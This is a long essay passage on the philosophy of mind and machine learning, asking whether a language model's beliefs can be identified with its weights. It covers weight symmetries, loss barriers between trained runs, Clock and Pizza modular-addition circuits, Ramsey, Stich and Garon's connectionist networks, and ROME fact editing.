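A barrier of zero doesn't show that two networks compute the same function. Consider networks of the form

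output = a₁·ReLU(x₁) + a₂·ReLU(x₂)

with the input (1, 1) and the target 4 as their only training example. One network has a₁ = a₂ = 2 and the other has a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1. Every mixture of them also outputs 4, since its two outgoing weights still add up to 4. The loss is 0 along the whole line. But for the input (1, 0), the first network outputs 2 and the second outputs 3.

The barrier is calculated from the loss, so it doesn't measure differences between networks that leave the loss unchanged. In the digit experiments, some mixtures of aligned networks had a lower loss on new images than either network. If reordering had turned B into an exact copy of A, every mixture would have been the same network, with the same loss. The aligned networks must therefore still have had different weights, and they probably made different mistakes, which the mixture evened out.

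A barrier can also remain between two networks that agree on all the data. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed such a pair. Each network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, between −1 and 1, and has two hidden layers of two units each. The task is to detect when x₁ is negative and x₂ is positive.

| | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | ReLU(1 − x₁) and ReLU(−x₂) | ReLU(1 − first unit) and ReLU(second unit) |
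| Network B | ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂ + 1) | ReLU(first unit) and ReLU(1 − second unit) |

Both networks subtract the two second-layer activations from 0 and answer "yes" if the result isn't negative. For inputs in the allowed range, both compute −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₂), so their exact outputs match as well as their answers. But averaging the two networks' parameters cancels all the first-layer weights and leaves only the biases. The resulting network gives the answer "no" for every input. None of the four ways to reorder the units removes this barrier.

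The networks do the same two jobs in a different order. A's first layer discards the size of x₂ whenever x₂ is positive, but keeps all the information about x₁. B's first layer does the reverse. The inputs (−0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.25) both produce the activations (1.5, 0) in A's first layer, but they produce (0, 1.5) and (0, 1.25) in B's. The hidden states therefore can't be matched one-to-one, so the networks have different tables under the organisation view. They have the same table under the function view if the table covers only the allowed inputs. For x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, which is outside the allowed range, A outputs −1 and B outputs −2.

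Ainsworth and colleagues built this pair by hand, so it doesn't contradict a conjecture about networks found by training. They take it to show that ordinary training is biased towards solutions that can be connected. The reason for this bias is still unclear.

### Why a feature ends up in a particular unit

In an ordinary network, the random starting weights determine which unit ends up with which role. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) shows that they often still do so even when the units are wired differently, so that swapping them is no longer a symmetry.

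A small version of one of their examples shows why. Two signals, p and q, reach a layer as the four numbers (p, 0.01p, q, 0.01q). The first unit receives only the first and last numbers, and the second unit receives only the middle two. The first unit can read p with a weight of 1 but needs a weight of 100 to read q, while the second needs a weight of 100 for p and 1 for q. Training tends to produce small weights, so the first unit should end up reading p in every run. Now suppose the four numbers are (p, p, q, q). Swapping the units still isn't an exact symmetry, because their wiring still differs. But each unit can read either signal with a weight of 1, so which unit reads p again depends on chance.

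Real data contain many such duplicates, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Bürgin and colleagues accordingly found that permanently setting some connections to zero left high barriers between separate runs, even though it removed the exact symmetries. Setting those connections to large random numbers, the same in every run, worked better. The units then started out so different that each feature had one unit that could learn it most easily, and the runs could be mixed with little or no reordering of units. How well the runs mixed also depended on the data. In networks with 64 hidden units, mixing two runs half and half lowered accuracy by 46.4 percentage points if the data varied in only 2 independent directions, but by 6.1 points if they varied in 32. Each figure comes from only two pairs of networks. Bürgin and colleagues expect large fixed weights to leave units less free to learn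 new features.

For a functionalist, a feature's position is the least interesting difference between two runs. The experiments matter more for showing how easily a data-dependent symmetry can arise. Swapping a unit that reads one pixel with a unit that reads its duplicate changes nothing as long as the two pixels match. Two runs can therefore look like reordered copies on every picture anyone has collected and still have different machine tables.

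### How many units recur in language models

In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues looked for units that recur across language models trained from different seeds. They ran five GPT-2 models on 100 million tokens and correlated the activations of every unit in one model with those of every unit in the others. Only 1% to 5% of the units had a counterpart that consistently activated on the same text. Many of these had a role that was easy to describe, such as switching off an attention head or making the next-token probabilities more or less concentrated.

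If the runs differed only in the order of their units, almost every unit would have had a perfect counterpart. The result is therefore strong evidence that GPT-2 models with different seeds aren't permuted copies of one another. It is weaker evidence that they are organised differently, because the test compares single units. If one model detects French text with one unit and another with the combined activity of five, each of the five might correlate only weakly with the first model's unit. A test that allowed simple combinations of units might find the same feature in both models.

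### Two ways to add on a clock face

Researchers know most about how separate training runs organise small networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which 9 + 5 makes 2. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer did this addition. The network represented each number as a point on a circle and added the angles. On a clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The sum is 420 degrees, which is one full turn and 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network used several circles, each with a different angle between consecutive numbers.

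Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that other networks used a different method. They named it the Pizza and the first method the Clock. A Pizza network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The point halfway between 270 and 150 degrees on the circle lies in the direction of 210 degrees, and doubling that gives 420 again. But the halfway point gets closer to the centre as the numbers get further apart. For 8 + 6, it lies at 87% of the circle's radius, and for 9 + 5 at 50%. For 4 + 10, the two points are opposite each other and the halfway point is the centre, which has no direction, so the network has to rely on its other circles for that sum. Small changes in a network's settings or starting weights could change which method it learned, and some networks used both.

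The two kinds of network can be equally accurate, but they compute slightly different functions. A Pizza network has more evidence for its answer to 8 + 6 than for its answer to 4 + 10 because 8 and 6 are closer together, and this affects the probabilities it outputs. The distance between the numbers has no such effect in a Clock network.

In 2025, Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that both methods are versions of a single algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem implies that any whole number from 0 to 14 can be identified by its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. For example, only 8 leaves remainders of 2 and 3. McCracken and colleagues found that units in these networks respond to roughly evenly spaced sets of numbers, which play the role of the remainders. Each circle narrows down the answer only roughly, and the network combines the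 circles to single out one answer.

This is a good argument that the networks share an algorithm at that level of description, but their hidden states still don't match. A Clock network's clues about 4 + 10 and 8 + 6 are equally strong, while a Pizza network's clues differ in strength, and relabelling the units doesn't remove that difference. Whether two runs have the same organisation therefore depends on whether the machine table has entries for "a clue from one circle" or for the activations that make up the clue.

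### The three views on separate runs

On the function view, separate runs almost always have different machine tables, because their outputs differ. The 100 BERTs had different tables, as did the 1,000 image classifiers, and nothing suggests that language models with different seeds give identical probabilities after every text. A supporter of this view could count tables as the same if they are close enough. But in a series of models, each can be close to the next while the first and last are far apart. If the first gives "Paris" 70% after some text, the second 71%, the third 72% and so on, the thirtieth gives it 99%.

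Two systems should not need the same table to share a belief. No two people react alike to everything, yet many of them believe that Paris is the capital of France. Two runs could likewise share that belief if they agreed on the rows that matter for it. The BERT experiment shows how hard it is to pick those rows. All the runs gave similar answers to ordinary questions about what follows from what, so one could easily have credited them with the same grasp of English, but their answers differed on the question about the doctor and the lawyer.

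On the organisation view, most separate runs also count as different if they are described unit by unit, since few units recur and Clock and Pizza networks have different hidden states. At a coarser level, some can count as the same, as with the shared algorithm for modular addition. Low barriers are not evidence for or against shared organisation, because a barrier measures how well mixtures of two networks perform, not what each network's own states cause. The relevant experiment is to change a state in one run, change its supposed counterpart in the other, and see whether the effects match.

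On the exact-weights view, separate runs all have different tables, and no experiment is needed to show this. Even the scales of the units differ in ways that affect later learning. Laurent and colleagues trained small networks with a penalty on large weights and found that none of them reached the rescaled copy of itself with the smallest weights. The problem with the view is that it treats all these differences alike. The BERT that got none of the doctor-and-lawyer questions right differs in its weights from the BERT that got 66% of them right, but each also differs in its weights from a reordered copy of itself that would give the same answer to every question.

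## Whether a belief can be a set of weights

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, built two small networks and argued that nothing in networks of this kind could be the belief that dogs have fur. They concluded that if human memory worked in the same way, people would have no beliefs either. Their networks make it hard to accept that each of a language model's standing beliefs, if it has any, is some of its weights, even though nothing else remains between conversations.

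### What common sense assumes about beliefs

The argument starts from the common-sense assumptions that beliefs are functionally discrete, have meanings, and help to cause behaviour and other beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues call these assumptions propositional modularity.

Beliefs are functionally discrete if someone can gain or lose them one at a time. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Common-sense predictions about what people will think and do also rely on what their beliefs mean. For example, people who believe that snow in the mountains will make the train late typically come to expect a late train when they learn that it has snowed there. This generalisation covers everyone with those beliefs, however much they differ in other ways.

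A story about Inspector Clouseau illustrates the causal role of beliefs. A butler tells him that he spent the evening at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief is enough for him to infer that the butler is lying. People ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which belief he used, or whether he used both.

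Older computer models of memory fit these assumptions. In one kind, every remembered proposition has its own node with links to the concepts it involves, so a programmer can delete one proposition and leave the rest alone.

### Two networks that learned about dogs, cats and fish

Network A classifies short sentences as true or false. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, which gives it 73 weights. Eight of the inputs encode the animal in the sentence and the other eight encode the property.

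| Sentence | Animal code | Property code | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true |
| Fish have gills | 11110000 | 00000011 | true |
| Cats have gills | 11001100 | 00000011 | false |
| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | true |

Ramsey and colleagues trained Network A on ten true sentences and six false ones until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also generalised a little. It classified "cats have legs" as true and "cats have scales" as false, though neither sentence was in its training set.

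Many weights and hidden units contribute to each answer, and each one contributes to many answers. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that no part of the network stores a single proposition. They therefore think it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that cats have fur played a role when the network classified a sentence about dogs. People ordinarily expect such questions to have an answer, as in Clouseau's case.

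Network B learned the same sixteen sentences plus "fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and Ramsey and colleagues found no particular difference that could be the new belief. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, and so would countless others trained on slightly longer or shorter lists. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that these networks share no feature that can be stated in terms of units and weights and used in a scientific law. In common-sense psychology, people who believe that dogs have fur are a psychological kind, but in a theory of such networks they would be "a chaotically disjunctive set".

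The argument applies only to networks that store information in a widely distributed way, have hidden units that don't stand for anything recognisable, and describe the mind itself rather than the hardware beneath it. If the best account of human memory turns out to be a network of this kind, Ramsey and colleagues say, then beliefs don't exist, just as phlogiston doesn't. They take no position on whether it will. Someone who is certain that people have beliefs can use the same argument against such models of memory.

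We already know that a language model is a network, but it might still store facts more separately than Network A does. Researchers have investigated this by editing facts in the weights.

### Adding a belief by changing four weights

The codes in the table make Network B a less convincing example than it seems. "Fish have eggs" is the only one of the seventeen sentences that switches on the ninth and tenth inputs. Those inputs are always 0 in Network A's training, so the eight weights leading out of them don't affect any of the sixteen answers, and ordinary gradient descent leaves those weights at their starting values.

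One could therefore teach the finished Network A about fish eggs by hand. For each hidden unit, we set the weight from the ninth input to

w₉ = w₁₅ + w₁₆ − w₁₀ − w₁₃

where each number refers to an input. "Eggs" switches on inputs 9, 10 and 13, and their weights now add up to w₁₅ + w₁₆, which is what "gills" contributes. The hidden units then respond to "fish have eggs" exactly as they do to "fish have gills", which the network accepts. Only four weights have changed, and all sixteen old answers are exactly the same as before.

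Ramsey and colleagues concede that their argument would be in serious trouble if someone found a hidden system by which such networks store propositions separately. The four weights are not such a system, because they work only if the new property has two inputs of its own, and each of the other sentences shares all its inputs with others. The edited network also gives the same answer about eggs as about gills for every animal, so it rejects "cats have eggs" as well. But the example shows that two trained networks can differ in many weights even when adding the belief requires few changes. Network B was trained differently, and that alone could have changed most of its weights.

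### Whether one stored fact can act without the others

Ramsey and colleagues assume that if the same units and weights encode several propositions, then all of those propositions are active whenever one is. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, offered a network as a counterexample. An even simpler one, with two weights and no hidden units, shows how a counterexample is possible:

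output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose question P has the code (1, 1) and question Q has the code (1, −1). With weights of 3 and 1, the network outputs 4 for P and 2 for Q. To remove its answer to Q, we change the weights to 2 and 2. It then outputs 0 for Q but still 4 for P. Removing only the answer to Q required changing both weights.

We can also split the original weights into two parts, (3, 1) = (2, 2) + (1, −1). The network lost the second part, (1, −1), which adds 1 − 1 = 0 to the answer to P. The network uses both weights to answer P, but the information about Q has no effect on that answer.

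Ramsey replied to Forster and Saidel that no feature of their model is both causally discrete and truly distributed. One could make a similar complaint about the two-weight network. Its answer to P depends only on the sum of the weights, and its answer to Q only on their difference. It therefore has two separate stores, which look mixed only because we list w₁ and w₂ instead of their sum and difference. Whether this saves the original argument depends on whether a combination of weights can be a part of the network. The same problem arose for the organisation view with the rotated residual stream, where a combination of coordinates played the role that a single coordinate had played before.

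Haybron (2000), in *The causal and explanatory role of information stored in connectionist networks*, argues that any problem here comes from superposition, not distribution. If a network spread one fact over a hundred weights that did nothing else, it would be no harder to tell when the network was using that fact. It becomes harder when the same weights also store other facts. We could separate the facts in the two-weight network because their codes are perpendicular and there is no activation rule. In Network A the codes overlap and the signals pass through four nonlinear units, so we have no similarly simple way to divide up the weights.

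The philosopher Andy Clark suggested that a belief caused an action if the agent would not have acted without it. This test doesn't require dividing up the weights. Someone who sees a car crash and phones for an ambulance would not have phoned without believing that there had been a crash, but would have phoned without believing that cats have fur. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, objects that the test fails for Clouseau. Suppose he drew his conclusion from the belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion, so the test would wrongly rule out the train belief as a cause.

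With access to hidden states, one can repair the test. Let *t* be 1 if Clouseau believes that the train is out of service, and let *h* be 1 if he believes that the hotel is closed. Each is 0 otherwise. In this network, the train takes priority:

T = ReLU(*t*)

H = ReLU(*h* − *t*)

suspicion = T + H

If he has both beliefs, T is 1, H is 0 and suspicion is 1. Changing *t* to 0 changes H to 1, so suspicion stays at 1, as Stich says. But if an experimenter sets T to 0 and holds H at its actual value of 0, suspicion falls to 0. This test correctly identifies the train belief as the cause.

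Another network could give the hotel priority, with H = ReLU(*h*) and T = ReLU(*t* − *h*). It computes the same function for inputs of 0 and 1, but when both beliefs are present it reaches the conclusion through H. So Clouseau can have used one belief rather than the other even though his function doesn't determine which. However, the repaired test needs hidden states that correspond to each belief, and Ramsey and colleagues say that networks like theirs lack such states.

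### Comparing activations instead of weights

Two networks with very different weights might respond similarly to the same sentence. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, held that the numbers in such networks correspond to features finer than everyday concepts. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, quotes his example of coffee. The patterns of activation for coffee in a cup, coffee in a jar and coffee with sugar differ but have what Smolensky calls "a family resemblance". If resemblance is enough for one network to use the concept on different occasions, it might also be enough for two networks to share it.

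Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed a way to measure such resemblance. They compared the distances between activation patterns within each network, rather than comparing unit 1 of one network with unit 1 of another. If both networks produce similar patterns for "dogs have fur" and "cats have fur" but a very different one for "fish have gills", they arrange these sentences similarly. Laakso and Cottrell found similar arrangements in networks that had learned the same categorisation task, even when the networks received their inputs in different codes. Neuroscientists use the same idea to compare brains with models, so they don't have to decide which model unit corresponds to which brain recording (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008, *Representational Similarity Analysis*).

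Distances between activation patterns are a good choice for networks like Network A. The network's hidden activations for "dogs have fur" are (21, 75, 73, 12), apparently in hundredths. Suppose its units use the logistic rule, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 that was common at the time. Reversing the signs of the first unit's incoming weights and bias then changes its activation from 21 to 79, because the curve is symmetrical. Reversing the sign of the outgoing weight and adding its old value to the output's bias cancels the change. Any of the four units can be flipped this way, and they can be put in any order, so Network A has at least 2⁴ × 4! = 384 symmetry copies, including itself, if no two units are identical or mirror images of each other. The activations of individual units differ between copies, but the distances between patterns are the same in all of them.

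Rescaling a ReLU unit does change the distances between hidden states, as it changes the similarity matrix. The table gives the distances from the hidden state at x = 0.5 to two others in the network 3·ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x + 1).

| Network | Hidden states at x = −1, 0.5 and 1 | Distance from 0.5 to −1 | Distance from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 0), (0, 1.5), (1, 2) | 1.5 | 1.12 |
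| First unit rescaled by 10 | (0, 0), (0, 1.5), (10, 2) | 1.5 | 10.01 |

In the original, the state at 0.5 is closer to the state at 1, but in the copy it is closer to the state at −1. A theory that identified shared beliefs by these distances could therefore imply that two networks with the same function and organisation don't share a belief. Centered kernel alignment, which The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes as the standard measure in machine learning, doesn't solve this problem. Rotations and changes to overall scale don't affect it, but a change to the scale of one unit does. One would first have to put every unit on a standard scale.

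The distances between pictures can also agree closely across two systems that respond to different features, if those features happen to occur together in the pictures. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues attribute some contradictory findings about brains and image-recognition networks to researchers drawing mistaken conclusions about mechanism from this kind of comparison.

Ramsey and colleagues have a more basic objection to treating activation patterns as beliefs. A network has a pattern only while it processes the sentence, and it can't have thousands of patterns at once, so at best a pattern is an occurrent thought. A standing belief could instead be the network's disposition to produce the pattern, just as a dry sugar cube is disposed to dissolve. Ramsey and colleagues accept that such dispositions last, but they object that in Network A the basis of one disposition can't be separated from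 the basis of another, so none of them could act alone as Clouseau's beliefs can.

### Belief without a separate inner part

In *Not The Mind's New Science?*, Tim van Gelder drew the opposite conclusion from the same networks. If they contain nothing that matches a belief, he takes this as evidence that beliefs were never discrete inner states, which he finds less paradoxical than saying that nobody believes anything. He cites Gilbert Ryle and Daniel Dennett, who had already rejected the inner-state picture. Ryle held that a belief is a disposition to behave in many ways, depending on the circumstances, and Dennett that it is an abstract state we attribute to a whole system to predict its behaviour.

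On either account, someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France will tend to say so when asked, book a ticket to Paris to visit the French government, and correct a friend who says Lyon. This behaviour requires a complicated internal mechanism, but van Gelder warns against confusing the causes of the behaviour with the belief itself. He compares the mind to an economy, which includes factories, rules and exchanges. If the comparison holds, a belief may not be any particular set of weights, just as inflation is not any particular factory.

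Ryle's account fits well with weight symmetries, since every copy of a frozen model has the same dispositions to respond to text. But it has the same trouble with actors and lookup tables as the function view. On Ryle's account, it is hard to identify which of Clouseau's beliefs led him to suspect the butler, because the two networks above have the same dispositions.

Egan accepts that beliefs are inner causes but rejects an inference that Ramsey and colleagues make about Network A. They argue that because no discrete part of the network represents a proposition, the representation plays no causal role. That follows only if a cause has to be a discrete part. Egan compares beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists say that the gene causes the disease, even though the complicated chemical structure that realises it may have no special significance in biochemistry. A belief could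 likewise be a single thing in psychology even if it is an arbitrary-looking set of weights in the theory of networks.

Her evidence that common sense requires no more than this comes partly from children. By the age of six or seven they are good at explaining what people do by what they believe and want, but nothing suggests that they have views about how beliefs work inside the head, and adults don't need such views either. Martin Davies had argued that common sense does require the same inner state to be at work whenever someone uses the same concept. Smolensky's patterns for coffee would not meet that requirement. Egan replies that in common sense a concept is a single ability, with no assumption about how the ability works.

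Egan's account still isn't behaviourism, because it requires a system's behaviour to come from its own inner workings. She imagines a robot that behaves just like a person because Martian scientists move its limbs and mouth by remote control. The robot's behaviour isn't caused by its own beliefs, and it may not have any. This requirement is fairly weak, however. A frozen language model would pass because it computes its own answers, and a device that looks up answers in its own memory might pass too. Egan does require inner states with the causal roles that common sense describes, but she doesn't say how closely a network would have to match them.

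Stich later doubted that such disputes could show that beliefs don't exist. If common sense is wrong about how separate beliefs are from one another, one could conclude that there are no beliefs, as chemists concluded about phlogiston, or that beliefs exist but we had misunderstood them, as astronomers concluded about the planets. Stich suspects that nothing settles which conclusion is correct. If so, we could not tell whether a language model has beliefs just by discovering how it stores facts.

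### The same belief in different networks

Philosophers distinguish types from tokens. The word "banana" contains three tokens of one type of letter, "a". If beliefs were type-identical to weights, believing that Paris is the capital of France would be the same thing as having certain weights at certain values. Token identity is a claim about one case at a time, for example that this model's belief is these weights, whatever the same belief may be in another model or in a person.

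Networks A and B already count against type identity, but a defender has an excuse. The two networks don't store quite the same information, so perhaps their weights differ for that reason. Symmetry copies remove the excuse. If we rescale the first unit of 3·ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x + 1) by 10 and the second by 4, then swap them, the function stays the same while the list of weights changes completely:

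| Network | First unit: in, bias, out | Second unit: in, bias, out | Output bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −1, 3 | 1, 1, −1 | 0 |
| Copy | 4, 4, −0.25 | 20, −10, 0.3 | 0 |

The output bias is the only number the lists share. If the copy stores whatever the original stores, storing it can't consist in having particular weight values.

A defender could look for a less specific property that the weights share. In the two-weight network, every setting that gives P an output above 3 satisfies w₁ + w₂ > 3. For Network A, one can write a longer inequality that requires the output for "dogs have fur" to be above 0.9. Every network of that design that accepts the sentence satisfies this inequality, including B and all the symmetry copies. So Ramsey and colleagues overstate their case if they mean that such networks share nothing that can be stated in terms of weights.

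But the inequality only restates the network's answer. It doesn't guarantee that a network that accepts "dogs have fur" will expect a newly described dog to have fur, whereas we ordinarily predict this of people who have the belief. To support such predictions, the shared feature would have to cover many answers and perhaps the states that lead to them. The weights would still realise the belief in each network, but it would be the same belief because of what the weights did.

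### One belief in one network

Token identity is consistent with these examples. If unit 17 helps a model recall the capital of France, unit 203 may do the same in a reordered copy. Someone can identify the original's belief with the weights of unit 17 and some others without claiming anything about the copy, just as someone can identify a particular human pain with a nerve state without claiming that an octopus has the same nerves.

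The weights also don't need to be a belief independently of the rest of the network. The four weights that encode what Network A learned about fish eggs would encode something else if an engineer put them in the same positions in a reordered copy, because each would connect to a different unit. But a banknote is still a piece of paper, even though the paper is a banknote only because a bank issued it.

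A different problem arises when beliefs share all their weights. Suppose that Network A has beliefs, and that its belief that dogs have fur and its belief that fish have gills are each the whole set of 73 weights. Then they are the same belief, yet a network could have either without the other. The defender has to pick out something smaller, such as the contributions (2, 2) and (1, −1) in the two-weight network. The file contains only their sums, 3 and 1, and there may be no unique way to split the weights of a network with nonlinear hidden units like this.

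Reordering is a problem for the view that a belief is a set of weights, even within a single network. Suppose an engineer reorders and rescales a model's units without changing its function. The model answers every question about France as before, so it seems to have kept its belief about Paris, but its old weight values are gone. If the belief survived, it was not identical to those values.

Identifying the belief with the connections rather than their current values doesn't help, because retraining could make the same connections store "Lyon". The defender can say instead that the belief is whatever currently does a certain job in this network. One set of weights did that job yesterday and another does it today, just as two people can hold the same office in succession. This seems to be the most defensible version of the idea that a belief is a set of weights. But it identifies the weights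 by their job, so we have to know what the belief does before we can say which weights it is.

### What the three views say about belief

On the exact-weights view, if we define beliefs by their place in the machine table, two networks share beliefs only if all their weights are the same. The overnight reordering would give the model a new table and therefore new beliefs, even though nobody could identify a belief it had lost. A supporter could avoid this by tying each belief to only some features of the table, but would then have to explain why the order of the units matters when other features don't.

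On the function view, symmetry copies share all their beliefs, and Networks A and B can both believe that dogs have fur if their responses agree in enough of the relevant cases. But the view can't distinguish a Clouseau who relied on the train from one who relied on the hotel if both would respond to everything in the same way.

The organisation view does distinguish them, because the conclusion comes through different hidden states. Symmetry copies also share their beliefs on this view, since their states match one to one. Applying the view to Networks A and B requires comparing what their hidden states cause, and distances between activations are only indirect evidence of that. If the two networks reach "dogs have fur" by different routes, a supporter of the view has to decide how much the routes can differ before the networks no longer share the belief. People who agree that dogs have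 fur presumably don't reach that belief by identical routes either, so under a strict standard two people would share very few beliefs.

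## What locating and editing facts in weights shows

If a belief is whatever weights currently do a certain job, someone should be able to find those weights in a language model. Researchers have tried this with simple facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. They look for the internal states that a correct answer depends on, then change nearby weights to see if the answer changes. Meng, Bau and colleagues did both in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), and much of the later work builds on their methods or disputes their conclusions.

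### Tracing a fact through the activations

Their method for finding the states, causal tracing, runs a model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle".

1. In the first run, the model reads the sentence normally, and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
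3. In the third, they keep the noise but put back one saved state at a chosen layer and token. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state carried information the answer needed.

Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion weights, answered correctly. The average probability of the right answer fell from 27.0% to 8.5% when they added noise to the embeddings of the subject's name. Restoring a single layer-15 state to its noise-free value at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. At that token, restoring the outputs of feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the sentence.

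Tracing locates a fact only roughly. Restoring the output of one feed-forward layer had almost no effect, so the figures of 6.6 and 1.6 come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once. Tracing also examines activations rather than weights, so finding which weights produce those activations requires another experiment.

### Rewriting a fact with a rank-one edit

That experiment was Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the outgoing weights of the hidden units in one feed-forward layer. If *k* is the list of the units' activations and W is the matrix of their outgoing weights, the layer adds W*k* to the residual stream. ROME treats W as a memory that returns the value W*k* for the key *k*. (These keys and values are unrelated to those in attention.)

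To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, ROME first averages the hidden activations at the end of "Eiffel Tower" over several short texts, which gives a key *k*\*. It then searches for an output *v*\* that would make the model answer "Rome" while changing as little as possible about what it takes the Eiffel Tower to be. Finally, it replaces W with

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*\* − W*k*\*) / ((C⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

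C is the sum of *kk*ᵀ over many ordinary keys. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 activation patterns on Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*. Of all the matrices that do this, W′ has the smallest sum of squared changes to the outputs for the ordinary keys.

An example layer has two hidden units and one output, with outgoing weights (3, −1). The ordinary keys are (2, 0) and (0, 1), so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The key to edit is (1, 1), whose output should change from 2 to 7.

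- C⁻¹*k*\* is (0.25, 1), and its product with *k*\* is 1.25.
- The output is 5 too low, so Λ = 5/1.25 = 4.
- The change is 4·(0.25, 1) = (1, 4), and the new weights are (4, 3).

The outputs for the two ordinary keys change by 2 and 4, so the sum of squares is 20. Adding 2.5 to each weight would also have given 7, but the sum of squares would have been 31.25.

Even this small edit changes both weights. In GPT-2 XL, the matrix has about ten million entries, and an edit generally changes nearly all of them a little. The new fact is therefore a pattern added to the whole matrix, not a group of weights that one could mark in the file. The part (1, −1) of the two-weight network that answered questions P and Q is a similar pattern.

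Meng and colleagues tested the method on thousands of false statements. The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-2 XL assigned a higher probability to the desired answer than to the alternative. For neighbouring subjects, the desired answer is the old one, since editing the Eiffel Tower's location shouldn't change the model's answer about where the Louvre is.

| | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
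|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The edits sometimes had sensible consequences. After an edit that put Liberty Island in Scotland, the model generated text that placed Loch Lomond near the island. But after an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model generated text that described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Edits also work in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

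### Editing where tracing doesn't point

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit at the same layer.

Tracing results and editing success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME's average scores were above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other measures of success and other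 editing methods. Even for erasing or strengthening a fact, adding the tracing results explained at most another 3.2 percentage points of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override information from other layers. Suppose layer 5 adds 4 to the score for "Paris". If someone edits layer 9 to add 8 to the score for "Rome", the model answers "Rome", although layer 5 is unchanged. Tracing the original model would have correctly pointed to layer 5, even though editing layer 9 was enough to change the answer. On the function view, only the changed answer matters. On the organisation view, it matters that the edited model still has the state that used to produce "Paris", which a question that avoids the edit might bring out.

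Their hypothesis is that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store any fact equally well. If so, finding a fact in layer 17 shows where this model happened to store it, but another of those layers could have stored it instead.

*CounterMoral* (2026), which edits a model's moral judgements, skips the tracing and applies ROME at a preset layer. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that one can sometimes find the edited layer afterwards, because the rows of the matrix that ROME adds are all multiples of one another, a pattern that ordinary training doesn't leave.

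### What an edited model can infer

Someone who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would also expect people near it to speak Italian. Researchers call "What language do people near the Eiffel Tower speak?" a two-hop question, because the model has to get from the tower to the city and then from the city to the language.

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) finds that ROME often fails on such questions. One reason is that "Rome" may become available only after the layers that could have used it to look up the language. Writing the fact into several layers raised accuracy by 15.5 percentage points. The paper also gives this as a 96% improvement, so accuracy must have risen from about 16% to about 32%. A fact that a model has to use at several stages may need to be stored in several layers.

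The location of the edit can't be the whole explanation. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) compared methods that change the weights with in-context editing, which only puts the new fact in the prompt. Both usually changed the direct answer but did much worse on questions that needed several steps, and this gap was larger in smaller models. Since in-context editing changes no weights, part of the problem must be that these models are poor at combining facts, or tend not to reason from false ones.

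Further edits to a frozen model can undo an earlier one, although conversations can't. In 2024, Akshat Gupta and colleagues made long series of ROME edits to the same model, which lost earlier edits and other abilities, at first gradually and then abruptly. They later found that some of the sudden collapses came from a flaw in the published code, not from the formula. Much less evidence exists on how a single edited fact holds up across months of varied questions.

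### Standards for calling a state a belief

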